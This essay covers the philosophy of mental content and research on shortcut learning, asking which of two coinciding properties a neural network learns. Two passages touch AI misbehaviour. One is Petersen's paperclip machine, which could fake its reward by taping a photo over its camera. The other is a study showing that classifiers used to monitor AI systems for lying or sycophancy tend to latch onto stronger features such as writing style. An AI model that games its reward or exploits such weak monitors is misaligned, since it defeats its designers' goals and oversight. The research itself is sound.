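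Fred Dretske discussed a similar case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts in *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. Some ocean bacteria that need to avoid oxygen contain tiny magnets, which pull them towards magnetic north and so down into mud with little oxygen. A bar magnet held above the bacteria can lead them upwards to their death. If the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free mud, they have misrepresented where it is, but if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have indicated it correctly and the bacteria were merely unlucky.

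Dretske first answered that a creature needs to be able to learn. An animal that can keep acquiring new ways to detect the mud has no fixed list of signals that its state could represent instead. Barry Loewer replied that learning ends at death, and by then the list is complete. For a network whose weights no longer change, the list is already complete when people start to use it.

### One mechanism under two descriptions

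Martínez gives an exact model of the problem in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*. A creature called Democritus has a brain mechanism that switches on whenever an orange, round thing is nearby and makes Democritus grab and eat the thing. Most of these things are peaches, which increase the creature's *fitness*, meaning here its number of offspring. Democritus inherited the mechanism partly because it had fed earlier generations.

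To describe the mechanism as an indicator of some property F, one sorts the occasions on which it operated into four groups. It can be on when F is present (a hit) or off when F is present (a miss). It can also be on when F is absent (a false alarm) or off when F is absent (a correct rejection). Writing w for the average effect on fitness in each group, Martínez defines the mechanism's fitness contribution as

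FC(F) = P(F) × [P(on|F) × w(on|F) + P(off|F) × w(off|F)] + P(not F) × [P(on|not F) × w(on|not F) + P(off|not F) × w(off|not F)],

where P(on|F) is the probability that the mechanism is on when F is present.

To see what happens when F changes, suppose that on 100 past occasions there was a ripe peach 36 times, an orange clay ball 4 times, an unripe green peach 5 times, and nothing of interest 55 times. The mechanism was on for the ripe peaches and the clay balls. Eating a peach adds 10 units of fitness, eating clay subtracts 5, and fitness stays the same when the mechanism is off.

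| | F = peach | F = orange, round thing |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 36, average +10 | 40, average +8.5 |
| Misses | 5, average 0 | none |
| False alarms | 4, average −5 | none |
| Correct rejections | 55, average 0 | 60, average 0 |
| Fitness contribution | 3.6 − 0.2 = 3.4 | 0.40 × 8.5 = 3.4 |

The two results must be equal. Multiplying P(F) by P(on|F) gives the probability that the mechanism is on *and* F is present, which is the share of occasions that are hits. The other three products work in the same way, so the formula reduces to

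FC(F) = (share of hits × w for hits) + (share of misses × w for misses) + (share of false alarms × w for false alarms) + (share of correct rejections × w for correct rejections).

This is the average fitness over all the occasions, however we group them, so F no longer makes a difference. Redescribing the mechanism turns four false alarms into hits and five misses into correct rejections, but Democritus's ancestors ate the same things and had the same number of offspring under either description.

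"Peach" and "orange, round thing" are two of many candidates. Martínez arranges them on a scale. The low end has the properties the mechanism detects most accurately, such as being orange and round, or even casting a certain shadow on the retina. The high end has the properties that explain the benefit, such as being nutritious or, at the extreme, being good for Democritus.

### Which of two mechanisms selection favours

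Martínez's equality compares two descriptions of one mechanism, so it doesn't imply that selection would favour two different mechanisms equally. Suppose a rival mechanism responds to the smell of peaches, so it is on for all 41 peaches and none of the clay balls. Its fitness contribution is 4.1, compared with 3.4 for the mechanism that responds to orange, round things, and selection should favour it if the two use the same resources to run.

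The advantage comes entirely from the nine conflict cases. Without the clay balls and green peaches, the two mechanisms would have been equally useful, just as the rules for sickness and red pots had the same training loss at the nursery. Engineers can therefore change which network they get by adding conflict cases to the training set. But Martínez's equality holds with or without conflict cases, so no network's score alone determines which description of it is right.

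In *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, Sober, Shapiro and Roche identify circumstances in which natural selection leads organisms to form a belief with the content X rather than one with the content "X or Y". They assume that a belief has a given content if and only if the belief and that content are positively correlated. Because the correlation need not be perfect, beliefs can still be false.

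### Selection of and selection for

Perhaps the reason a mechanism succeeds can determine its content. Elliott Sober illustrated the relevant distinction with a child's sorting toy. *From Toys to Games* describes a toy that contains balls of different sizes and colours and has four platforms with holes, wide on the top platform and narrow on the bottom one. Suppose all the smallest balls are green and no others are. When a child shakes the toy, only green balls reach the bottom, but they get there because they are small.

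In Sober's terms, there was selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small ones. Sober (2008) defines both terms for organisms in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*. There is selection of a trait if organisms with it are fitter on average than those without it, and selection for a trait if having it *causes* organisms to survive and reproduce better. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, so there was selection of both traits, but selection for pumping only.

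In *What Darwin Got Wrong*, Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued that if two traits always occur together in a population, there cannot be selection for one and not the other. *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (Sober 2010) reconstructs their argument. A claim that there was selection for only one of the traits depends on what would have happened if one had occurred without the other. There is a fact about that only if a mind does the selecting or there are laws about which traits selection favours. Natural selection involves no mind, and Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini held that there are no such laws, because whether a trait helps depends so heavily on circumstances.

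Sober rejects the claim about laws. Gravity also depends on circumstances, since every nearby mass affects it, and physicists include those masses in the law. Biologists have similar generalisations. According to one from R. A. Fisher, if a population mates at random and sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, selection will favour producing daughters when there are too many males.

Sober also replies that "selection for" is an ordinary causal claim. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accept that one can find out whether the whisky or the ice makes a drinker tipsy by serving each without the other. Biologists can similarly disable each of two genes that always occur together while leaving the other intact. It is hard to see why the method should work for drinks but not for genes. Fodor later denied that the book had rejected such facts, and said its main thesis was that there could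 be no theory about them.

Sober seems right about hearts and sorting toys, but his distinction does not settle what the frog represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry explains that frogs got food by detecting small, dark, moving things. The appearance of these things and their food value both helped cause the frog's detector to be selected, so neither is a by-product like the heart's thumping.

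The nursery's program is more like the frog than the toy. Its response to red pots lowered the training loss, but only because the staff had put the sick plants in them. A full explanation of why training produced these weights would include both the pots and the sickness.

### Training history

If selection doesn't fix the content, something else about the model might. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that the internal states of language models can be about the world outside text, regardless of how people interpret them. In a later discussion of the paper, they say that a theory of content for neural networks should distinguish content from mere correlation, explain how error is possible, identify which internal states have content, and help predict the effects of intervening on them.

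One approach applies the teleosemantic idea to machine learning. If training selected an internal state because it carried information about some feature, then the state has the function of representing that feature. The approach allows for error, since a state can fail to perform its function. But the contents it assigns can be surprising. According to *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, the states of a language model initially represent statistics about which words occur together, and further training redirects them towards the beliefs people express in text and labels. By the same reasoning, the nursery's program might represent "the staff labelled this one sick" rather than sickness or red pots.

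Karen Neander's version of the theory rules out more candidates. She holds that evolution can select a system only for sensitivities it actually had. The frog's visual system has never been sensitive to nutrients, so its state represents something small, dark and moving. By this standard, the nursery's program represents red pots, because it has never responded to leaves. The difficulty is that the frog also responds to patterns of light on its retina, which are even better candidates if responding is what counts. Neander answers that the frog responded to the light only as a means of responding to the object. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, cites several philosophers who think this answer fails.

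*A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (Buckner 2022) raises what is probably the most damaging objection to theories that rely on learning history. If a state represents only what it correlated with perfectly during learning, it will often have a definite content, but learners could never make mistakes while learning, which is plainly false. If a weaker correlation is enough, mistakes are possible, but the state will correlate to some degree with many things. A state in a bird that catches insects, for example, might correlate with houseflies, flies, prey, and small, dark, moving specks. The nursery's photographs are a problem even for the strict version, because both sickness and red pots correlated perfectly with the label.

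A theory based on history also has to account for "Swampman", a creature that has the internal organisation of a thinking being but no evolutionary or learning history. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) reports that the philosopher Nicholas Shea accepts the awkward result that such a creature's states would have no settled content at first. He thinks they could acquire it as the creature interacted with its surroundings and learned from feedback.

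### What the user of the signal needs

Ruth Millikan looks instead at the part of the system that uses the signal. The frog's tongue and stomach can feed it only if the dark speck is food, so for Millikan the frog's state means "frog food", and a frog that snaps at a pellet is wrong.

Her critics object that the user needs too many things. A peach helps Democritus only if nobody has poisoned it and no predator is waiting beside it. Neander's example is the male hoverfly, which chases anything that looks like a female. The chase produces descendants only if the female is fertile and is not eaten before she lays her eggs. It seems absurd that a fly's brain represents all of this.

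Millikan replied that the signal must also carry information about what it represents, and a male hoverfly cannot tell a fertile female from an infertile one. Martínez answers that the signal carries this information anyway. Most things that trigger it are females, and most females are fertile, so a fertile female is more likely to be nearby when the signal occurs.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues that the purposes of the people who use an AI system, not its training history, should determine what the network represents. A system's *deployment function* is whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. A component's function is whatever it does that contributes to the system's function, even if no engineer knows about the component. The paper compares such components to the minerals in Roman concrete, which formed tiny plates that made the concrete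 resist seawater. The Romans wanted durable concrete and did not know about the plates, but the minerals still had the function of forming them. The main argument for the theory is that interpretability researchers mostly want to explain how well a model does the job people now use it for.

On this theory, the nursery's program is a sickness detector because the nursery uses it as one. When it misses a sick plant in a grey pot, it misrepresents the plant. But a program that examined leaves badly would be a sickness detector for the same reason, so the nursery can't use this description to work out which program it has. If a pottery shop bought the same program to count red pots, the program would become a pot detector without any change to its weights. The theory works better for the program's components. The part that responds to red helps find sick plants, when it helps at all, by detecting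 red pots, so detecting red pots is its function.

### Behaviour in conflict cases

Engineers usually want to know what a model will do when an input has one property but not the other. They can test this by swapping markers on an X-ray, repainting a pot in a photograph or, with a language model, changing the information it has about its situation. If the answers change with the pot, the model tracks pots. Carnap took a similar view of the linguists who studied Karl. He thought they disagreed about what Karl would say of a horned horse.

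This approach gives definite answers that don't depend on anyone's purposes, but it brings back the disjunction problem. If the content of a state is whatever the state responds to, including in conflict cases, the state is never wrong. A network that labels horses and a few cows "horse" would represent "horse, or cow of this sort", even though it might be a horse detector that makes mistakes.

One can try to separate errors from correct responses by looking at what happens next. A reader who commented on the dialogue about interpretability proposed shining a torch on the cow. If the observer confidently expected the light to show a horse, the observer was wrong. Buckner bases his theory on such corrections. He holds that a state's content is whatever a predictive learner comes to track better over time as it responds to its own failed predictions. A child who calls a fox a dog may have represented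 dogs all along, if the child's own surprises would gradually lead it to exclude foxes.

Buckner designed the theory for whole agents that learn by prediction, and it is hard to apply to an ordinary classifier. The nursery's program outputs one label and predicts nothing further. If engineers retrain it, the result depends on the labels they choose. Labelling pictures of sick plants in grey pots "sick" would move the program towards tracking sickness, while labelling the same pictures "healthy" would move it towards tracking pots. Neither change would show what the program represented before retraining.

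### The mechanism inside the network

Two networks that give the same answers may compute them differently, so what a network represents might depend on how it computes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) develops this idea. Researchers write down a simple causal model of a task, with a variable for each step. In one example, a variable stands for whether two of the inputs are the same. If a group of units in the network has the same causal role as that variable, those units represent sameness. Researchers can test this claim by intervening on the units and checking whether the output changes as the simple model predicts.

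Engineers might use this method to find units in the nursery's program that respond only to the pot and control the answer. Finding them would be more informative than any score, because the result would apply to pictures nobody has tested. But the method assumes, as the paper acknowledges, that the network's inputs and outputs already have content. Researchers can call something "sameness of facial expression" only after deciding that the inputs represent faces. The causal diagram of the nursery's program would look the same whether its output meant "sick" or "in a red pot".

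*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes two kinds of principle that could determine what a model's state represents. According to information principles, a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions, which may be those of training. According to use principles, what a state represents depends on how the system uses it. In the nursery example, if the relevant conditions were those of training, information principles would not determine whether the state represents the pots or the sickness, because the two coincided in training.

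### The cluster behind the success

Martínez proposes that the mechanism represents a whole cluster of useful and detectable properties, in roughly Boyd's sense of "cluster". He thinks it was a mistake to look for a single property on the scale from "orange and round" to "good for Democritus". The mechanism could evolve only because useful properties and detectable ones kept occurring together near Democritus's ancestors, and something must have kept them together.

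Martínez starts with the properties that explain why the mechanism survived, such as being orange, round and nutritious. He then finds the process that kept those properties together, here the reproduction of peaches, and adds every other property that the same process keeps with them, such as a certain DNA. Several processes may qualify, since the Earth's whole ecosystem also helps to keep peaches nutritious, so he chooses the one that holds the smallest set of properties together. The English name for the resulting cluster is "peach". If a scientist shows Democritus a cardboard orange, the mechanism switches on and misrepresents it as a peach.

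Artiga makes two objections in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*. First, patterns of light on the retina also help explain why the mechanism survived, and the recipe doesn't exclude them from the cluster, so the cluster may not be "peach". Second, animals seem to represent some properties, such as redness, that may not be clusters of this kind. Artiga keeps Millikan's user, whose needs exclude the patterns of light. From the remaining properties, he selects the one that best explains why the others occur together. In his medical example, cystic fibrosis explains a patient's inflamed lungs and infertility, but neither of these explains the cystic fibrosis.

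Both proposals concern simple states in animals, but one can try applying them to classifiers. Sickness explains why the nursery's plants have spotted leaves, attract the staff's attention and end up in red pots. On Artiga's theory, the program that responds to pots may therefore represent sickness, and a program that responds only to treatment may represent tuberculosis. The second program would then have the content its designers intended, but it would still miss every untreated patient. In the COVID-19 collections, the compilers' choice of sources kept illness together with a certain style of image. On Martínez's proposal, the content might therefore be "comes from the COVID-19 repository", which is closer to what those networks detected.

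### When there may be no answer

Bergman suggests that the frog's state has no single content. In his view, it is indeterminate between "fly", "food" and "small, dark, moving thing" in a way similar to the vagueness of "bald". Philosophers accept that some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. As evidence, he observes that philosophers cannot even agree on which answer a successful theory should give for the frog. He does not think human beliefs have this problem, because people also use them in inferences, which narrow down their content.

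The designers of a classifier don't need to settle this question. The nursery's program will miss the same plants whether it is a good detector of red pots or a bad detector of sickness. Which property it learned depends on how it behaves when going by pot colour and going by sickness would give different answers, and the staff can investigate that without deciding which answers count as the program's own mistakes.

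Which property a state tracks matters more if the state is a goal. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, argues that knowing a machine's state is not usually enough to determine what the machine values. He imagines a paperclip-making machine that is rewarded whenever its camera shows large piles of paperclips. It could also earn the reward by taping a photograph of paperclips over the lens. The reward might be a loose instruction to make paperclips, which the machine has evaded, or an exact instruction to obtain images of paperclips, which it has followed. Petersen compares this with the frog because in both cases a chain of causes leads to the behaviour, and it is unclear which link is the content. For the machine, the candidates include the designers' intentions, the paperclips and the digital image.

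Petersen has come to sympathise with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who doubts that there is a definite fact about what the frog represents. Dennett also thinks that a richer connection with the world leaves fewer interpretations open. If the frog snapped only when an infrared sensor responded too, "small, dark, moving thing" would no longer explain its behaviour, because the target would also have to be warm. A frog that left for another pond when someone kept throwing pellets at it would be an even better candidate for representing flies.

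Petersen proposes the same remedy for goals. Designers could reward the machine for the feel of wire passing through it and the sound of clips landing on the pile, as well as for the images. No single signal would then explain what the machine does, and "make paperclips" would become a more plausible description of its goal. He thinks evolution did something similar by rewarding people for eating, having sex and caring for their young, which together usually lead to descendants. But people have found ways to get many of these rewards without having children. A machine that could fake the images, the sounds and the feel of the wire all at once could likewise get its rewards without making paperclips, and only then would its designers learn whether it went on making them.

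## Which of two coinciding properties training selects

When two rules have the same training loss, training often produces the same one nearly every time. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which Shah and colleagues joined a handwritten digit to a photograph in every picture. One class always had a 0 and a car, and the other always had a 1 and a truck. Either half of the picture was enough for a network to get a perfect score. Every network they trained relied on the digit, and its answers stayed the same when the researchers replaced the photograph. Larger networks did this too, and so did groups of networks that combined their answers.

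The labels fit both properties equally well, so something else must determine which one the network learns. Researchers have traced this to the network's design, its earlier training and the *optimiser*, the procedure that adjusts the weights.

### Colour first, orientation last

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, looked for an order of preference among properties that coincided exactly. They used pictures of simple figures that varied in colour, size, shape and orientation. In the training pictures all four properties changed together, so one class might contain only small red squares at a certain angle. The test pictures mixed the properties, which made most of them conflict cases.

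All three kinds of network the researchers trained sorted the test pictures almost entirely by colour. With three classes, a network that goes only by colour should still get a third of the mixed pictures right on shape, because colour and shape match the same class that often. Two of the networks scored about a third on every property except colour. The third network also responded a little to size, less to shape and least to orientation. The order hardly changed when the researchers repeated the training ten times with different starting weights. When they left colour out, the networks sorted by size instead.

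With photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then on gender, then on age. A program meant to sort faces by age could therefore learn to sort them by ethnicity if the two coincided in its training pictures. The three properties together did not fully explain the networks' accuracy, so the networks were probably also using something that nobody had labelled.

Scimeca and colleagues think the order reflects how simple each property is to compute. To estimate this, they looked for the smallest network that could memorise the labels for each property. Colour needed about 1,200 weights, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while orientation needed more than 273,000. They connect this with an earlier theoretical result about networks whose weights someone sets at random. The probability of getting a rule f is at most roughly

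2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f, and a and b are constants, with a above zero. If a were 1, a rule that needed ten more bits to write down would have a ceiling about a thousand times lower.

Training doesn't set weights at random, so the result is only suggestive, but a second experiment gives it some support. The researchers took networks that already sorted by size, shape or orientation, shifted their weights by a random amount, and retrained them on the ambiguous pictures. After a large enough shift, these networks ended up sorting by colour. Networks that already sorted by colour returned to it even after large shifts.

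Which rules count as simple depends on the network's design, much as "green" was the more complicated word for Goodman's speaker of "grue". *Neural Redshift* (2024) found that the tendency towards simple rules depends on common components such as ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero. Networks with other components can lack this tendency, and the researchers used this to reduce shortcut learning. Doing the same would require knowing roughly how complicated the intended rule is.

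### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's *predictivity*, which is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, from its *availability*, which is how easily the network can extract it from the input. Both affect which feature a network uses. Predictivity can be calculated from the data alone, but availability also depends on the network.

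To vary the two independently, they generated artificial data. Each example starts as two numbers, one for the shortcut and one for the core feature that the designers intend. In an example of class y, which is +1 or −1, each number z comes from a bell curve with mean yμ and standard deviation 1. The feature's predictivity is the chance that the sign of z matches the class:

ρ = P(y = sign(z)) = ½[1 + erf(μ/√2)],

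where erf is a standard function from statistics. If μ is 0, the sign is no better than a coin toss, and if μ is 1.28 it is right 90 per cent of the time.

The researchers then changed how they encoded the two numbers in the network's 100-number input. *Amplification* multiplies a feature's contribution to the input, much as a bigger pot takes up more of a photograph. *Nesting* scrambles the feature by passing it through layers of a random network, which a learner has to undo to recover the feature.

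When both features were right 90 per cent of the time, networks relied more on the amplified one. The researchers calculated how heavily the best possible classifier would rely on each feature. With enough amplification, networks relied more heavily than that on a shortcut that was right only 85 per cent of the time. This bias was larger in deeper networks and almost absent in linear models, which only add up weighted inputs.

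The training data in these experiments included examples where the two features conflicted, and the labels of those examples matched the core feature more often whenever it was more predictive. Availability outweighed that evidence, so it should matter at least as much when the data contain none.

Hermann and colleagues also derived a formula for a simple network with one hidden layer of ReLUs. If feature 1 has amplification a₁ and mean μ₁, and feature 2 has a₂ and μ₂, the network's sensitivity to feature 1 minus its sensitivity to feature 2 has the same sign as

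(a₁μ₁)² − (a₂μ₂)².

Suppose feature 1 has an amplification of 4 and a mean of 0.5, so it is right about 69 per cent of the time. Feature 2 has an amplification of 1 and a mean of 1.28, so it is right 90 per cent of the time. Multiplying amplification by mean gives 2 for feature 1 and 1.28 for feature 2, and the network is more sensitive to feature 1 even though it is less reliable. If the two features are equally predictive, the more amplified one always has the larger product. In a linear network, the difference is zero whatever the amplification. The derivation assumes, among other approximations, that the network is very wide and that the data vary little within each class.

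Photographs gave similar results. A network trained on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of birds on land or water, relied on the background more than the background's predictivity justified. Hermann and colleagues concluded that backgrounds must be more available than birds. That conclusion would be circular on its own, because the only evidence of the background's availability was the network's reliance on it. They therefore shrank the backgrounds, removed patches of them or took away their colour. Each change improved the network's accuracy on birds in front of the wrong background.

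Availability is still hard to measure in advance. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) lists several rival measures, including how well a simple linear classifier can read the feature from the network before training. In practice, availability is also not fully independent of how well a feature predicts the label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) varied a shortcut's correlation with the true label and found that its measured availability rose with the correlation.

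### The optimiser and the amount of data

The choice of optimiser can change which property a network learns, even if the network and the data stay the same. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in that weight affects the loss. A weight with a gradient of 0.1 moves a hundred times as far as one with a gradient of 0.001, so the network comes to rely more on the feature that helps most at the start. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales the steps so that the two weights move by more similar amounts.

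Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, compared Adam with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. In one test, every handwritten 0 had a red patch in the corner and every 1 or 2 had a green one, so digit and patch colour coincided exactly. The researchers then swapped the colours. A network trained with SGD correctly classified 66.6 per cent of the pictures with swapped colours by digit, and one trained with Adam classified 86 per cent correctly.

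They also used the pictures that join a digit to a car or truck, but made the digit contradict the label in 5 per cent of the training pictures. Accuracy on the worst group was 0.8 per cent with SGD and 14.2 per cent with Adam. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data raised it to 71.0 per cent with SGD and 84.7 per cent with Adam, which shows that a network can encode the intended property even when its answers follow the other one.

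More data of the same kind may not lead a classifier to learn the intended rule. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest message that describes both a rule and the labels the rule fails to predict. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and the intended rule takes 400, and correcting the shortcut's errors takes an average of 0.1 bits per example. The intended rule gives the shorter message once there are more than 3,000 examples. Marty and colleagues found that networks moved from simple shortcuts to complex features in much this way as the training set grew. But if the shortcut makes no errors, its message stays 300 bits shorter however many examples the designers collect.

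### Earlier training

Most language models now learn a new task after *pretraining*, in which they predict missing or upcoming words in large collections of text. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, tested how pretraining affects what a model learns later. They built 20 ambiguous tasks, each pairing a grammatical feature with a superficial one. In one task, every sentence in the first class had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", and no sentence in the second class had either.

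They pretrained versions of the language model RoBERTa on between one million and one billion words and compared them with the public version, which was trained on about 30 billion. Most of the models could learn the grammatical features when the task was unambiguous. When it was ambiguous, the models with less pretraining mostly relied on the superficial feature, and only the public version regularly used the grammatical one. A model therefore needs much more text to start favouring a grammatical feature than to learn to represent it.

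More pretraining also reduced the number of conflict cases a model needed. In one task, 10 conflict cases among 10,000 examples were enough for the public version to switch to the grammatical feature, while the version pretrained on a billion words needed 100.

A model's earlier training can also affect what it infers from a few examples in a prompt, even though the prompt doesn't change its weights. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) gave GPT-3 models examples in which two features predicted the labels equally well. The models strongly favoured sentiment over details such as punctuation.

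### Ranking 37 features of text

In 2026, researchers working on AI safety compared many more features. They trained classifiers on passages in which two features coincided, then tested them on the two missing combinations:

| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | training, class X | test |
| English | test | training, class Y |

The classifier put Spanish prose in class X and English code in class Y, so it had learned to detect the language. Language was therefore the stronger of the two features for the model.

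The researchers used 37 features, including all capitals, confident wording, medical subject matter and the presence of a false claim. They could build all four combinations for 663 pairs of features. They trained on each pair in both arrangements, such as Spanish code against English prose and Spanish prose against English code, which made 1,326 contests. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked whether each one had the right features. Both classes drew on the same pool of topics.

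The main model was Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight language model. In some tests the researchers *fine-tuned* it, meaning they continued training all its weights on the new task. In others they left its weights unchanged and trained a *probe*, a simple linear classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input. One probe used the average activity over the whole passage, and another used only the activity when the model was about to answer.

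For each contest, they measured how far the classifier leaned towards one feature over the other on the test passages. The unit was the natural logarithm of the odds, in which a score of 5 means odds of about 148 to 1. They averaged the scores from the two missing combinations to get a margin D. They found that they could give each feature a single strength s such that

D(A, B) ≈ s_A − s_B.

Chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of their game. If language had a strength of 9, code 4 and lying 1, the formula would predict margins of 5 for language over code, 3 for code over lying and 8 for language over lying.

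To test the formula, the researchers left out one pair at a time and predicted its result from the others. They predicted the correct winner in 92.4 per cent of pairs for fine-tuning and 96.5 per cent for probes. R² for the size of the margin was 0.74 and 0.85, respectively. The formula also implies that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, and this held for more than 98 per cent of triplets with either method. Differences in passage length, topic or layout predicted the winner little or no better than chance.

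### Why one number can be enough

For probes, a short calculation shows where such a strength could come from. Let **a** be the average change in the model's activity when feature A is present, and **b** the same for feature B. Suppose that the two changes simply add up. Measured from the midpoint between the classes, the average passage with both features is then at (**a** + **b**)/2, and the average passage with neither is at −(**a** + **b**)/2. A simple probe scores a new passage by its position along the line between them, which has the direction **a** + **b**. A conflict case with A but not B is at (**a** − **b**)/2, so its score is

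(**a** + **b**) · (**a** − **b**)/2 = (|**a**|² − |**b**|²)/2.

The terms that involve both features cancel. If A changes the model's activity more than B does, the score is positive, which means that the probe follows A. The strength of each feature is half the square of the change it makes.

The measurements roughly agreed with this account for probes that used the whole passage. They agreed less well for fine-tuning, where a single planted word or a random string of characters was much stronger than expected from its effect on the average activity. The researchers couldn't determine why.

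### The weakness of lying and harmfulness

Language and "leetspeak", which replaces some letters with digits, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and references to being an AI were among the weakest. People who monitor AI systems often want classifiers for these weaker features. If every lie in a training set were also written in a casual style, a classifier would probably learn to detect the style.

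The researchers also tested whether the lies were too subtle, since a passage needed only one false claim to count as a lie. They made the weaker feature more extreme where they could. In one new passage, every sentence was false, including one that attributed the tides to clockwork engines under the Atlantic. Such changes moved fine-tuned classifiers towards the weaker feature by 3.7 on average, but most clear contests had margins well above that. Probes moved by about 0.2. A fine-tuned classifier trained on emotional lies and unemotional truths still sorted the passage about the tides by its unemotional tone.

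The researchers repeated the tests of these features on a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. All the features became stronger under fine-tuning. Harmfulness gained the most and became fairly competitive, but the others remained weak. The full set of features also ranked similarly in four other models, especially for probes.

### Where the ranking fails

Strength was not the only factor. How the two features' values were paired usually made little difference, but in fine-tuning it sometimes changed which feature the model learned. The model learned mood when confident passages were happy and hesitant ones were sad, but it learned confidence when the pairing was reversed. Reversing the pairing also changed whether the model learned sycophancy or hesitant wording. Such changes in what the model learned were more common when its internal activity already linked the two features, but the researchers found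 no rule that predicted them.

Results were unstable when the two features were similar in strength. In about 40 per cent of these training runs, the fine-tuned model gave nearly every passage the same label and so used neither feature. Repeating the training sometimes changed which feature the model used. The ranking also held only partly when six features coincided instead of two.

Conflict cases helped, and their number mattered more than their share of the training set. The researchers also tried adding one missing combination to the training data, labelled according to the weaker feature. At the nursery, this would mean adding sick plants in grey pots, labelled "sick". The new pictures would rule out "in a red pot" but not "sick or in a red pot", and only healthy plants in red pots could separate the second rule from "sick". In the text experiment, the classifier got the combination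 still missing from training right for 69 per cent of feature pairs. It usually failed when the gap in strength between the two features was above about 12.7, and most of the failures involved safety-related features such as lying.

These results should be treated with caution because an AI system ran most of the experiments, which a person had designed, and nobody reviewed its code in detail. The person who wrote up the work thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, but gave the overall story about an 80 per cent chance of being right. The main worry was the passages, which the researchers had only spot-checked. Tests on other models don't remove that worry, because a flaw in the passages could affect every model in the same way.

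### Naming the intended property

The most direct remedy is to tell the model which property the labels mark. In the same experiment, the researchers added a sentence to the prompt naming one feature and telling the model to ignore everything else about the text. Fine-tuned classifiers moved towards the named feature in the large majority of cases, including most of those where they had previously favoured the other feature. In the 27-billion-parameter model, this worked well even when the named feature was lying.

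The outputs of probes that averaged over the passage barely changed, even though the instruction came before the passage and could have affected how the model processed it. The instruction changed the model's answer but not its internal activity while it read the passage, which is all these probes use. An engineer therefore can't correct a lie detector built from such a probe just by describing lies in the prompt.

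The same remedy had mixed success in the GPT-3 study. Instructions and meaningful label words often shifted the models towards the intended feature, but strong preferences for the other feature were hard to overcome.

The designer doesn't need to know what the rival property is or have any conflict cases, but must be able to put the intended property into words. The model must also already connect those words with the right property. The nursery's image classifier couldn't use such an instruction because it takes no words as input.

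### Training rules that disagree

Another approach is to train several rules and choose between them afterwards, as Lee and colleagues did with their two-headed network. They explain that rewarding the heads for disagreeing isn't enough, because one head could give the opposite answer to the other on every new picture while using the same feature.

They therefore penalise *mutual information*, which measures how much can be inferred about one head's output from the other's. Suppose each head outputs yes for half the new pictures. If the heads always agree, or always disagree, either output determines the other, and the mutual information is one bit. If they are independent, both output yes for a quarter of the pictures, and the mutual information is zero.

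Training two networks separately did not work, because both tended to learn the same easy feature. On the version of Waterbirds without conflict cases, the better of two separate networks had a worst-group accuracy of 36.0 per cent, compared with 82.4 per cent for the heads trained to differ. Choosing between the heads needs few labels, and one label was enough for pictures that each contained a digit and a vehicle. An engineer may not need any new labels, because a heat map of a training picture can show that one head responds to the digit and the other to the vehicle.

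The designer needs a collection of unlabelled conflict cases and a way to recognise the right answer to a few of them. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) points out that methods of this kind depend on additional unlabelled data. More photographs from the same nursery would not help, because the sick plants would all be in red pots again. The designer does not have to guess the rival property in advance, but one of the heads has to learn the intended one.

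The penalty may also push the heads away from the right pair of rules if the two properties are strongly linked in the new data. Illness and treatment, for example, are not independent in any hospital. On CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities, the method's worst-group accuracy was 55.0 per cent, even though the training data included some conflict cases. Just Train Twice reached 81.1 per cent when its developers tuned it using labelled groups.

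### Removing a feature from inside the network

The designer can also find which parts of the trained network it relies on and remove those that should not matter. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) describes one such method, SHIFT, and tests it on a classifier built on Pythia-70M, a small language model, and trained on short professional biographies. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so gender and profession coincided exactly.

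The method relies on *sparse autoencoders*, additional networks that break a model's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers found 67 features that contributed to the classifier's accuracy. A person looked at the texts that activated each feature and decided whether it was relevant to someone's profession. The researchers then set the 55 features judged irrelevant to zero. For the method to work, many of these had to be related to gender. The researchers could then retrain the classifier on the same ambiguous biographies.

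They tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched each person's profession and gender, and the accuracy on profession for the group with the worst result:

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| After removal | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| After removal and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
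| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

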